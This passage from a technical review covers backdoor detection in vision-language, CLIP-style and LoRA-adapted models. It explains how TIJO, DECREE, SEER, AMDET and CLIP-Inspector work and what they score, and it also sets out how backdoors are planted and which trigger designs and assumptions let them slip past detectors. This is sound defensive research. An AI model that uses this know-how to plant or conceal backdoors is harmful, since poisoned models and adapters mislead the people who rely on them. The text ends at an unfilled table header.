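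The results by architecture are more puzzling. Three of the ten architectures scored exactly 0.50 in every fold for all five types of trigger. Chance does not produce results that regular, particularly with about five models per fold. The classifier may have given every model the same score, perhaps because the histograms for those architectures were all alike. Five other architectures, from the MCAN, NAS and MFH families, averaged between 0.60 and 1.00. Walmer and colleagues infer that architectures encode backdoors in very different ways. That may be true, but with so few models per fold the high scores could be due to chance, and the 0.50s could result from a problem with the histogram.

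Backdoors in question answering models may still leave a trace in the weights that this test missed. Walmer and colleagues examined only one feature of one layer, a histogram of the final layer's weights, which discards a clue that other researchers had found in that layer. Each row of the final layer holds the weights for one possible answer. Reese and colleagues describe work by a team at the University of California, San Diego, which found that when every triggered input leads to the same class, the row for that class tends to have an unusually large sum. A histogram pools all the rows, and a question answering model has so many possible answers that one odd row would barely change it.

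Pooling the ten architectures probably hurt as well, since weights may differ far more between architectures than between clean and trojaned models. TrojVQA has 84 models of each architecture, more than the 50 or so that the linear method needs, although only 24 of them are clean. Training a separate classifier for each architecture on sorted weights from every layer would be a much fairer test of weight analysis than the histogram was.

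### Backdoors in small add-ons

Size is less of a problem when the attacker distributes only a change to a model. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter contains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W is 3,000 by 3,000 and the adapter has rank 16, the two thin matrices contain 96,000 numbers in total, compared with 9 million in W. People share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, and a defender who downloads one already has the difference from the original model.

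Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for such adapters. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, linking one trigger to one response, so it should concentrate the change BA in a few directions. The detector looks at one late layer of the language model, where the adapter changes four matrices of the attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different words. For each matrix it computes five numbers:

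- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

Logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using the same split for all three.

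| Part | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Building the detector | 400, from eight datasets | 100 |
| Testing | 50, from four of the same datasets | 50 |

The poisoned adapters had 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data poisoned. Half respond to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly. No single measurement accounts for this accuracy, since the most useful one differed from model to model and the overall size of the change had an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone.

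The detector got its perfect score on an easy test. The test adapters have the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the ones used to build the detector, and the attacker does not try to evade detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the poisoned adapters by trigger and poisoning rate but do not say which ordinary datasets were used to train them. If these differed from the clean adapters' datasets, the detector may have learned that difference instead of signs of poisoning. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean adapters.

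All three language models take only text, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about multimodal models. People also fine-tune vision-language models with LoRA, and the same 20 numbers would be easy to compute for those adapters. But the backdoor might leave a different pattern if the trigger is a patch that reaches the language model through the vision encoder, or if the attacker puts the backdoor only in the encoder.

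## How does a search for the trigger in image and text together expose a trojaned model?

A histogram of the final-layer weights barely separated TrojVQA's trojaned models from its clean ones. Trigger inversion did much better on the same collection. The defender picks a possible target output and uses optimisation to search for an input change that makes the suspect model give that output on every input. If the search succeeds unusually well for one output, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, though it takes much more computation than analysing weights.

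Sur and colleagues designed TIJO (Trigger Inversion using Joint Optimization) for question answering models with dual-key backdoors. It searches for a word trigger and an image trigger at the same time. On TrojVQA's dual-key models it reached an AUC of 0.92, while existing methods that search in only one modality did no better than guessing.

### Searching for one trigger

Suppose a model's backdoor needs only a word, and the defender wants to know whether some word makes it answer "wallet". They have a few clean pictures with questions. They put a candidate word in front of every question and compute

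loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gives to "wallet")

If the model gives "wallet" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and if it gives 0.95, the loss is 0.05. The defender looks for the word with the lowest loss.

They could try every word in the vocabulary, but they would have to repeat this for every possible answer. Sur and colleagues use a shortcut from Universal Adversarial Triggers, a method that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019 for finding words that make ordinary language models err. Each word has an embedding e, and the gradient g gives the direction in which moving the current word's embedding raises the loss fastest. The estimated effect of replacing the current word w with word i is

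estimated change in loss = (eᵢ − e_w) · g

For example, if embeddings had two numbers, with the current word at (1, 1) and g = (2, −1), switching to a word at (0, 2) would change the loss by an estimated −3, and switching to a word at (2, 1) would change it by an estimated +2. The defender would therefore switch to the first. Each estimate takes one quick multiplication instead of a run of the model. It is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss changes linearly between two words. Because the actual change is not linear, the defender recomputes the gradient after each switch and repeats the process.

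An image trigger is in one respect easier to search for than a text trigger, because gradient descent can adjust pixels by small amounts. Neural Cleanse used this approach to find triggers in image classifiers in 2019, and many later methods build on it.

The search works partly because it doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a finding from TrojAI that a trojaned model's output often changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger. When it does, many rough copies of the trigger also activate the backdoor.

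### Why a search for one key fails

A dual-key model learned from its counter-examples to answer normally when only one trigger is present. If the defender tries the correct word, "consider", on clean pictures, the model answers as usual because the patch is missing. The loss for "wallet" stays high, so the defender has no reason to prefer "consider" to any other word. A search for the patch without the word fails for the same reason, so the defender cannot find one key first and then use it to find the other.

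The loss may still fall somewhat during such a search, since a large enough change to the image can push almost any model towards almost any answer. But it also falls in clean models, so the drop doesn't help distinguish them from trojaned ones.

Real dual-key models with a solid patch often respond to the trigger word alone, but a word search had an AUC of only 0.41 on them, probably because it averages the loss over questions. If the correct word cuts the loss to 0.1 on 30% of the questions and leaves it at 6 on the others, the average is still 4.2. A common answer such as "yes" could easily have a lower loss than that in any model, clean or trojaned.

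### Searching for both keys

The natural remedy is to adjust the word and the patch together:

minimise over w and p: average of L(y, f(w + q, D(x with p)))

Here x is a clean picture, q its question, w the candidate word, p the candidate patch and y the answer under test. D is the object detector, f is the network that combines the detector's output with the question, and L is the loss from above.

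Sur and colleagues could not recover the patch by optimising its pixels through the detector. A patch that starts as random pixels may fall outside all of the detector's boxes, and then the gradient does not show how to improve it. They tried forcing the detector to place a box around the patch, but the detector still kept too little information about it and the gradients vanished. The attacker's patches get through the detector because they are optimised to imitate a particular object, but the defender does not know which one.

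TIJO therefore skips the pixels and changes the detector's output directly:

minimise over w and v: average of L(y, f(w + q, D(x) + v))

Each box is described by a list of numbers. The image trigger v is a list of the same length, and TIJO adds the same v to the lists for all 36 boxes. At each step, TIJO adjusts v by gradient descent and uses the first-order rule to choose a new trigger word w. Sur and colleagues start v at random values between 0 and 1, start w at the first entry in the vocabulary, and stop after 15 steps.

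This puts the search on the same side of the detector as the backdoor. However, v need not correspond to any patch that someone could put in a photograph, because a real patch mainly changes the boxes near it, while v changes the description of the whole scene.

### From losses to a decision

The defender doesn't know the target output, so TIJO repeats the search for every answer the model can give. Walmer and colleagues avoided the 1,000 most common answers when they chose target outputs for TrojVQA, so a defender can't save time by testing only those. The models therefore have more than 1,000 possible answers, and at 15 steps per answer, checking one suspect model takes over 15,000 steps.

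There may be faster ways to run this sweep. K-Arm, a TrojAI method for image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe, works on one label at a time and tends to return to the labels where the search is going well. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search fully for every label. Sur and colleagues did not use a method like this.

After the sweep, the defender keeps the lowest loss across all answers. The example below uses invented losses and three answers instead of the full list.

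| Answer under test | Clean model, joint search | Trojaned model, word search | Trojaned model, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| "red" | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "wallet" | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| Lowest loss | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.05 |

The word search makes the trojaned model look like the clean one. In the joint search, its loss for "wallet" collapses to 0.05.

The defender still needs to know how low a loss is suspicious, and this is where the model collection comes in. Sur and colleagues ran the sweep on every labelled model and trained a logistic regression on the results. If it learned, for example,

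probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^(4 × lowest loss − 3))

then the clean model above would score 0.01 and the trojaned one 0.94. This is a very small meta-classifier compared with those that take in thousands of weights. It can't memorise what a particular trigger looks like, because it receives only a measure of how well the search went.

In the test on all dual-key backdoors, the logistic regression with the best threshold classified 85.6% of the models correctly, compared with 81.6% for a fixed cut-off on the loss. Sur and colleagues attribute the difference to each architecture having its own range of losses. That explanation is doubtful if the regression received only the lowest loss, because it would then amount to a cut-off itself and could not adjust for architecture. The gain may instead come from choosing a separate threshold in each round of cross-validation.

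### Results on TrojVQA

Sur and colleagues compared TIJO with the weight histogram and three existing trigger inversion methods. DBS searches for text triggers by starting with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually narrowing it to one. Neural Cleanse and its refinement, TABOR, search for image triggers. Sur and colleagues also ran TIJO with only its word search or only its image search. The figures are AUCs, and a dash means they reported no result for that combination.

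| Backdoor | Weight histogram | DBS (text) | Neural Cleanse (image) | TABOR (image) | TIJO, word only | TIJO, image only | TIJO, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.61 | 0.89 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Solid patch | 0.53 | – | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.58 | – | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Dual-key, solid patch | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
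| Dual-key, optimised patch | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All dual-key | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Existing inversion methods fail on dual-key backdoors, even when they work well on backdoors with a trigger in only the image or the text. TABOR scores 0.98 or 0.99 when the backdoor needs only a patch, but 0.48 when it also needs a word. DBS drops from 0.89 to 0.48 when the backdoor needs a patch as well as a word. Several scores are below 0.5, but reversing the verdicts wouldn't help a defender, because cross-validation often gives scores a little below 0.5 when the measurement contains no information.

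Sur and colleagues summarise TIJO's improvement over the best single-modality methods as a rise in AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The 0.6 comes from the weight histogram, which does not search for a trigger in either modality. The existing inversion methods scored about 0.5, so TIJO's lead over them is larger than the reported rise. The most informative comparison is probably with TIJO's own image search, which works on the same detector output and scored 0.67. Adding the word search raised the AUC by 0.25.

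The image-only score of 0.67 is above chance because of a few architectures. In the MCAN and NAS families, trojaned models tended to have lower losses than clean ones even without the trigger word. Sur and colleagues infer that these designs are poorly suited to dual-key backdoors. Walmer and colleagues had found that in stronger architectures, including the large NAS model, the backdoor was more reliably limited to inputs with both triggers. Both findings can be true, because a model's backdoor can activate only when both triggers are present while the model is still unusually sensitive to one of them.

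TABOR's results also complicate the argument against searching in pixels. TABOR adjusts pixels across the whole picture and passes them through the object detector, yet it detects nearly every backdoor that needs only a patch. Pixel search apparently fails when it starts from a small random patch or has to progress as fast as a word search. Sur and colleagues did not test TABOR's image search together with a word search, so it isn't clear that a joint search has to use the detector's output.

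TIJO does worse on optimised patches than on solid ones, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.97, whereas the weight histogram did better on optimised patches. This is probably because solid-patch models rely heavily on the word, so the joint search has less to find in the image. Backdoors with optimised patches require both the patch and the word. The 0.86 is also a rough estimate, with a spread of 0.10 across the five folds.

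Sur and colleagues also tried screening individual inputs with an existing method, STRIP-ViTA. It mixes the picture with a random one, replaces some of the words in the question, and checks how much the answers vary, since a triggered input should keep producing the same answer. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of clean inputs, it let through 65% to 77% of the triggered ones. The method replaced 30% to 70% of the words, so it probably often removed the trigger word, which a dual-key backdoor needs in order to activate.

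### What the search depends on

The search works much better when v is added to all 36 boxes. When Sur and colleagues added it only to the box the detector ranked highest, the AUC on all dual-key models fell from 0.92 to 0.72. It fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for solid patches and from 0.86 to 0.65 for optimised ones. They think changing every box gives the optimisation a better chance of finding the trigger. The top-ranked box also contains a different object in each picture, and it may have little effect on the network's answer.

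The choice of measurement matters even more. TIJO records both the loss and the success rate, which is how often the recovered trigger makes the model give the answer under test. In the joint search on dual-key models, the loss gives an AUC of 0.92 and the success rate only 0.53, although the success rate seems the more natural sign of a backdoor. The success rate does work well for single-modality searches, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 on the matching single-key backdoors.

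Because the search can vary both v and a word, it can make clean models give a chosen answer too. The success rate measures only how often that answer ranks first, while the loss also reflects the model's confidence in it. Suppose a clean model gives "wallet" a probability of 0.4 and its next choice 0.3, and a trojaned model gives "wallet" 0.99. Both count as complete successes, but their losses are 0.92 and 0.01. Some clean models also have a joint-search loss near zero, so the loss doesn't always distinguish them from trojaned models.

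Penalising large values of v had little effect on dual-key detection, where the AUC was 0.92 with a weak penalty and 0.91 with a stronger one. But for solid-patch backdoors that need no trigger word, the AUC fell from 0.99 to about 0.90. In image classifiers, a planted trigger often stands out because the search can make it very small, and K-Arm uses this to decide which label to pursue. Size does not help TIJO in this way, perhaps because adding v to every box is already so unlike the real trigger.

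More steps improved detection but took longer, so Sur and colleagues chose 15 as a compromise. They report that TIJO converged in 10 to 15 steps, while DBS needed 80 to 100 steps that each took about as much computation.

### Did it find the real trigger?

A low loss might mean that the search found the planted backdoor or some other weakness in the model. The recovered words are good evidence that it found the backdoor. In the joint search on dual-key models, the recovered word matched the planted one in 75.6% of cases. In the word search on models with a text-only backdoor, it matched in 95%. Random guesses from a vocabulary of thousands of words would almost never match.

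Many of the misses were close. TIJO returned "disease" for "diseases", "hotpads" for "potholders" and "horrifying" for "terrifying", presumably because their embeddings are near those of the planted words. Other misses were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool".

The image half of the trigger is harder to check because v is a list of numbers, not a picture. Sur and colleagues put the recovered triggers back into clean inputs and measured how often trojaned models gave the target answer. For backdoors that need only a patch, this success rate was between 91% and 100% for every architecture. For dual-key backdoors, it depended heavily on the architecture. It was about 95% for the smallest model, an efficient version of a design called Bottom-Up Top-Down, and less than 30% for the large NAS model. The joint search can therefore lower a model's loss enough to make the model look suspicious without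 recovering a trigger that works reliably.

They also tried to turn v into an image patch. They stamped a 64-by-64-pixel patch on clean pictures and adjusted it until the detector's output for the boxes overlapping the patch resembled the output with v added. Some results looked rather like the planted optimised patches, but the patches rarely activated the backdoor. Success rates were mostly near zero, and the best average for any architecture was 27%. A defender who uses TIJO can often identify the trigger word and the target output, but usually cannot produce a picture that demonstrates the attack.

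### How far the result extends

All the AUCs come from five-fold cross-validation on the part of TrojVQA intended for building detectors. Sur and colleagues report no results on the separate test part, which has unseen triggers and would have been a better check.

This is less damaging than it would be for a classifier trained on weights, because the logistic regression never sees the triggers. The larger worry is that Sur and colleagues tuned their method by comparing numbers of steps, ways of applying v and types of measurement on the same models they used for the final scores. They also searched for exactly one word and placed it at the start of the question, where every trigger word in TrojVQA is. TIJO would need changes to find a trigger of several words, and the number of possible combinations would grow quickly with its length.

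The method also assumes that the object detector is clean. If an attacker trained the detector to report a false object whenever it saw a certain patch, the second network could be clean, and TIJO would have no backdoor to find there.

Its sweep also needs a fixed list of answers, so it cannot run unchanged on a model that writes free text. For text-only language models, one TrojAI team avoided this problem with BAIT, a method that searches for the target output instead of the trigger. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts followed by a possible first word of the target output. When that word is correct, a trojaned model tends to continue with the rest of the attacker's text, even without the trigger. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 in tests that included backdoors with two text triggers, one in the system's instructions and one in the user's message. If vision-language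 models have the same tendency, a defender might be able to ignore the number of keys.

No later detector appears to have improved on TIJO's result for TrojVQA. Reese and colleagues still gave the same figure, 0.92, in January 2026, and Huster and colleagues did not test their linear weight classifier on this collection. In *BackdoorVLM*, a version of the dual-key attack made two newer models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, describe a picture of the attacker's choosing in 98% of triggered cases, although it did much worse at swapping one concept for another.

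*InverTune* (2025) applies a different form of joint search to CLIP-style encoders. These models have no list of answers to try, so it searches for an image trigger using both image and text embeddings.

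## How are backdoors found in CLIP-style encoders?

TIJO takes each answer a question answering model can give and looks for a trigger that forces it. A CLIP-style encoder has no list of answers, because it outputs an embedding (512 numbers in common versions of CLIP), and the attacker can choose any embedding as the target.

The defender's job is easier in one respect because each of the two encoders takes only one kind of input. A word can't trigger a backdoor in the image encoder, and an image patch can't trigger one in the text encoder, so it is enough to search for a single trigger.

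But a missed backdoor can do more damage, because many systems share the same encoder. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, point out that many developers of vision-language models take a published vision encoder and freeze it, so that further training can't make it worse. LLaVA uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders this way, and MiniGPT uses an encoder called EVA. Such systems inherit any backdoor in the encoder, even if their own training data is clean.

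### Why scanning a downstream classifier fails

A defender could train an ordinary classifier on top of the suspect encoder and scan that classifier with an existing tool. Feng, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). They trojaned an image encoder so that any picture with the trigger got the embedding of a photographed house number "1", and then trained three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse, which flags scores above 2 as suspicious, gave 2.18 for the classifier of house numbers, but only 1.23 for one of animals and vehicles and 1.49 for one of traffic signs. The scan therefore works only if the classifier's classes include the attacker's target, which the defender doesn't know.

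A meta-classifier would avoid this problem, but shadow models can take even longer to make here than for question answering. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours for making one trojaned encoder by CLIP-style training. At that rate, making as many trojaned shadow models as Xu and colleagues used (2,048) would take about 11 years on one machine. Fine-tuning an existing encoder is much faster, but researchers have mostly built encoder detectors that search for triggers instead of using a meta-classifier.

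### Searching without a target

Feng and colleagues based their own detector, DECREE, on a side effect of the attack. If the trigger sends every picture to the same target, all triggered pictures have nearly the same embedding. They measured the average cosine similarity among the embeddings of 1,024 random photographs, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
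|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Trojaned | 0.24 | 0.99 |

A defender can look for this collapse without knowing where the target is. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes a batch of unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder:

minimise the size of m, subject to: average cos(E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99

E is the encoder, and x′ is a picture stamped with a pattern t through a mask m, as in Xu and colleagues' shadow models. Any encoder will give the stamped pictures similar embeddings if the patch covers enough of each one. A trojaned encoder needs a much smaller patch, because its training created a shortcut.

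DECREE divides the size of the recovered trigger by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For one set of encoders trojaned with a white square, the recovered trigger had an average size of 114 out of a possible 3,072, a ratio of 0.037. The planted square covered almost 10% of the picture. Feng and colleagues think the recovered trigger is smaller because the encoder learns only part of the planted one.

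DECREE detected 330 of 333 trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones, with an AUC of 0.998. It is fast because it searches for only one trigger per model, taking 15 to 20 seconds for a small encoder.

Most of this evidence comes from encoders trained on images alone. Only 72 of the 333 trojaned encoders are versions of CLIP, and all three misses are among them. In those three, the attacker's target was a set of captions containing the word "one", such as "a photo of the one". Feng and colleagues suggest that several captions are a more scattered target than a single image, so the embeddings of triggered images are less alike.

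The trojaned encoders also had strong backdoors. When the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%. They tested three newer attacks separately and missed two. One of these succeeded less than 10% of the time, so missing it matters little. The other used a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which a search for a small patch is poorly suited to find. Its recovered trigger scored about 0.23, far above the cut-off of 0.1. The colour of a patch also affected the score, with green and purple squares scoring about 0.08, close to the cut-off.

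### Searching for the trigger and the target together

DECREE can tell a defender that a target exists, but not what it is. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, recover both. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so they represent the unknown target as a text embedding F and adjust it along with the patch:

minimise over m, t and F: (1 − S) + λ₁·(size of m) + λ₂·(distance from F to F₀)

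S is the average similarity between the embeddings of the stamped pictures and F. The first term increases this similarity, and the second keeps the patch small. The third keeps F near its starting point F₀, the average embedding of all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, so that the search stays among embeddings that real text could produce. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. When Zhu and colleagues started F at a random point instead, the search often got stuck.

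After each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In one model whose planted target was "airplanes", that word rose from 34,662nd place to first after one iteration. In the clean version of the same model, the top words kept changing and were mostly unrelated. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Neural Cleanse would need about 20 days to try a vocabulary of this size one word at a time, while SEER takes less than ten minutes.

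SEER searches jointly for the target text and one trigger, which is always in the image, whereas TIJO searches jointly for two triggers and must be given the target.

SEER flags a model when its suspicion score, −ln(1 − S), is above 3, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95. Zhu and colleagues tested it on five combinations of attack and CLIP architecture, with ten clean and ten trojaned models for each. It detected 46 of the 50 trojaned models and flagged none of the 50 clean ones. In 45 cases it also found the target word or a close variant, such as "birds" for "bird". It detected all ten models whose trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, so a penalty on mask size doesn't always prevent SEER from detecting large triggers.

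Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing these models' scores, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Some averages were also close to the threshold, at 2.63 for clean models of one architecture and 3.25 for models trojaned with BadEncoder, an attack designed for encoders. A threshold set on other models might well have produced some false alarms or more misses.

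### Triggers in the text

DECREE and SEER look for triggers in images, but an attacker can also trojan the text encoder, and people share fine-tuned text encoders online. Wang and colleagues designed AMDET for this case.

A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens and computes an embedding for each one. Wang and colleagues found that when a sentence contains the trigger, all its tokens end up with similar embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. They call this assimilation and observed it in CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP.

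The explanation is attention, the step in which each token takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A clean encoder puts most of the weight on the start marker, but a trojaned encoder with the trigger "zzzz" puts most of it on "zzzz" when given "zzzz a man with glasses". During backdoor training, attention shifts to the trigger at almost the same time as the tokens become more similar to each other.

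Attention in a clean encoder also concentrates on one token, the start marker, so it isn't obvious why concentrating on the trigger should make the tokens alike. Wang and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The first is that attention concentrates more strongly on the trigger than it does on the start marker. The second is that the start marker adds only a short vector to the mixture, so the other words still matter, while the trigger's vector is about as long as theirs.

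An invented example shows the effect of the second assumption. Suppose two words each give 90% of their attention to a shared token and 10% to themselves, and all the vectors are at right angles. If the shared token's vector is as long as the others, the outputs are

0.9·t + 0.1·a and 0.9·t + 0.1·b

and their cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. If the shared vector is only a tenth as long, the similarity drops to 0.45.

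Image encoders seem to behave in a similar way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, report that attention in a triggered picture goes almost entirely to the trigger. They use this to screen individual pictures by gradually covering each one. The embedding of a triggered picture hardly changes until the covering disables the trigger, then changes sharply. Like other ways of screening inputs, their method needs a triggered picture to detect a backdoor.

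### How AMDET searches

AMDET lets a defender try to produce assimilation without knowing the trigger. It inserts an artificial embedding v right after the start marker in ordinary sentences and adjusts v by gradient descent. Because v need not match a real word, the defender doesn't have to search through the enormous number of possible word sequences. A single embedding can also stand in for a trigger of several tokens.

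The search minimises a total of three losses:

total = −(similarity among the tokens of the sentence with v)
  + λ·cos(f(sentence), f(sentence with v))
  + γ·cos(f(sentence with v), g(sentence with v))

The encoder under test is f, and g is a reference model, either the official CLIP release or an earlier version from the same family. The first loss rewards assimilation. The second rewards a v that changes the meaning of the sentence, as a backdoor would. The third rewards a v to which the suspect and the reference respond differently. (Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check the code for the weights λ and γ, which Wang and colleagues give as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another.)

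AMDET then tests v on other sentences. It flags the encoder if the token similarity exceeds 0.8 in at least 99% of them and the embedding with v points away from the original in at least 95%. A third condition, on the shape of the loss around v, is meant to filter out natural backdoors. The whole check uses 4,000 sentences and takes five to six minutes on a gaming graphics card.

A defender can also load v into an image generator and inspect the images. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, these images resemble those that the real trigger produces, so the defender can see the attacker's target without knowing the trigger words.

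### Results on 3,600 encoders

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on a much larger collection of encoders than Feng and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues had used. They trained 20 trojaned encoders for each combination of three base models, two kinds of target (a text embedding or an image embedding) and 15 trigger lengths (1 to 15 tokens), for a total of 1,800. They also fine-tuned 1,800 clean encoders on ordinary captions to control for the effect of fine-tuning.

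The counts in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall if each row has 300 trojaned and 300 clean encoders.

| Base model | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Trojaned caught | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% | 275 | 40 |
| CLIP | image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% | 272 | 38 |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% | 294 | 39 |
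| LongCLIP | image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% | about 284 | about 39 |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% | 239 | 0 |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% | 236 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, recall is 275 of 300 backdoored encoders, or 91.67%, and precision is 275 of 315 flagged encoders, or 87.30%. AMDET's average F1 score is 89.90%, but its errors differ by encoder type. On CLIP and LongCLIP, it finds most backdoors but also flags about 13% of clean encoders. On SigLIP, it flags no clean encoders but misses a fifth of the backdoors.

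If 10 of the 1,000 CLIP text encoders in a repository were trojaned, AMDET would catch about 9 of them but also wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. It would be more useful for checking a single encoder that someone already suspects.

On CLIP, trigger length had little effect on recall, which stayed above 90% for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. Recall fell to about 80% when Wang and colleagues planted up to five separate triggers in one encoder. They also report high recall against an attacker who tries to suppress assimilation during training.

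### The need for a reference model

Wang and colleagues ran the search with each loss removed in turn, apparently on CLIP.

| Losses used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.65% | 97.33% |
| No reward for assimilation | 65.43% | 48.57% |
| No reward for changed meaning | 55.76% | 100% |
| No comparison with the reference model | – | 0% |

Without the reference model, AMDET detected no backdoors. One likely reason is that clean encoders also contain embeddings that make all the tokens alike. A fine-tuned copy inherits these embeddings, so the search may find one of them instead of the planted backdoor, and the shape test then rejects it. When the reference model is available, the third loss steers the search away from inherited embeddings because they have much the same effect on the suspect and the reference.

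The defender therefore has to know which model the suspect came from and trust that model. If the official release had a backdoor, the suspect and the reference would respond to its trigger the same way, and the comparison would make the backdoor harder to find.

With all three losses, AMDET's precision is 75.65% in this table, compared with about 87% for CLIP in the main table. If this experiment used equal numbers of clean and trojaned encoders, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so 13% may be too low an estimate of the false positive rate.

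### When the encoders are untouched

DECREE, SEER and AMDET assume that the backdoor is in an encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who leaves both encoders unchanged. In this scenario, a company without the means to train a model sends its labelled pictures to an outside provider, who adapts CLIP to the company's categories and returns the result.

CLIP normally classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The provider uses prompt tuning, which replaces "a photo of a" with artificial embeddings that suit the task better. In the version that Jindal and colleagues study, a small two-layer network computes these embeddings separately for each picture, and training changes only that network.

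A dishonest provider can plant the backdoor in the small network. The trigger is a faint change to the whole picture and barely moves its embedding. But the small network produces almost the same prompt embeddings for every triggered picture, and these shift the text encoder's output so that the target class becomes the best match. Both encoders remain identical to OpenAI's, so a detector that examines only the encoders cannot find the backdoor.

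This attack does bring back something the defender had lost. The finished product is a classifier with a list of classes, so a sweep is possible again. For each class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for one change δ, to be added to every picture, that makes the classifier choose c:

maximise over δ: average of [ score of c − highest score of any other class ]

The search can change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. This limit replaces the preference for small patches in Neural Cleanse and DECREE, and suits faint triggers that cover the whole picture. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the classes and takes only 32 steps per class.

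A backdoor's target class should have a recovered trigger with an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss. CLIP-Inspector measures how far each class is from the average on both, combines the two into one score, and flags the model if the highest score is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean. This threshold is low for the highest of 50 classes. If the scores were normally distributed, the test would flag a clean model about two times in three. Jindal and colleagues mention elsewhere that they disregard recovered triggers that work on less than half of the pictures, which probably prevents most of these false alarms.

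The experiments covered 50 models, with one clean and four trojaned models for each of ten image datasets. The four attacks included adding an invisible pattern to the picture and warping it slightly.

| Detector | AUC | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 6 hours |

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two trojaned models and flagging one clean one. It also identified the right target class for 37 of the 40 trojaned models. Neural Cleanse does no better than guessing because it can make any model, clean or trojaned, predict almost any class if its patch can change pixels without limit.

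CLIP-Inspector's accuracy of 94% is less impressive given that flagging every model would have scored 80%. It raised one false alarm among only ten clean models, so its true false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. All three errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the classifiers were also poor at their ordinary task. Weak backdoors were less of a problem. CLIP-Inspector found one in the ImageNet model even though the attack worked on only 20% of triggered pictures.

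Jindal and colleagues made detection easier by choosing 50 candidate classes for each dataset and always including the real target. A defender with a 1,000-class model would have to check every class, which could take up to 20 hours at the same speed. CLIP-Inspector also found backdoors that they had planted in three image encoders, without any prompt tuning. It again needed a list of classes that included the target, so it can check an encoder for a particular use but can't show that it is free of backdoors for every use.

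## How are backdoors found in vision-language models that generate text?

CLIP-Inspector can test every possible target because the models it inspects choose from a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models that write free text have no such list, so most detectors for them look for side effects of the backdoor that appear on clean images, rather than searching for the trigger.

### What the attacker can plant

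The table gives attack success rates (in per cent) for backdoors with the five kinds of target in *BackdoorVLM*, planted in LLaVA-1.5 by poisoning about 1% of the training data. The last two columns are for the same models, which were trained with a trigger in both the text and the image.

| Planted behaviour | Text trigger | Image patch | Pattern blended over the image | Text and image together | Those models, text alone |
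|---|---|---|---|---|---|
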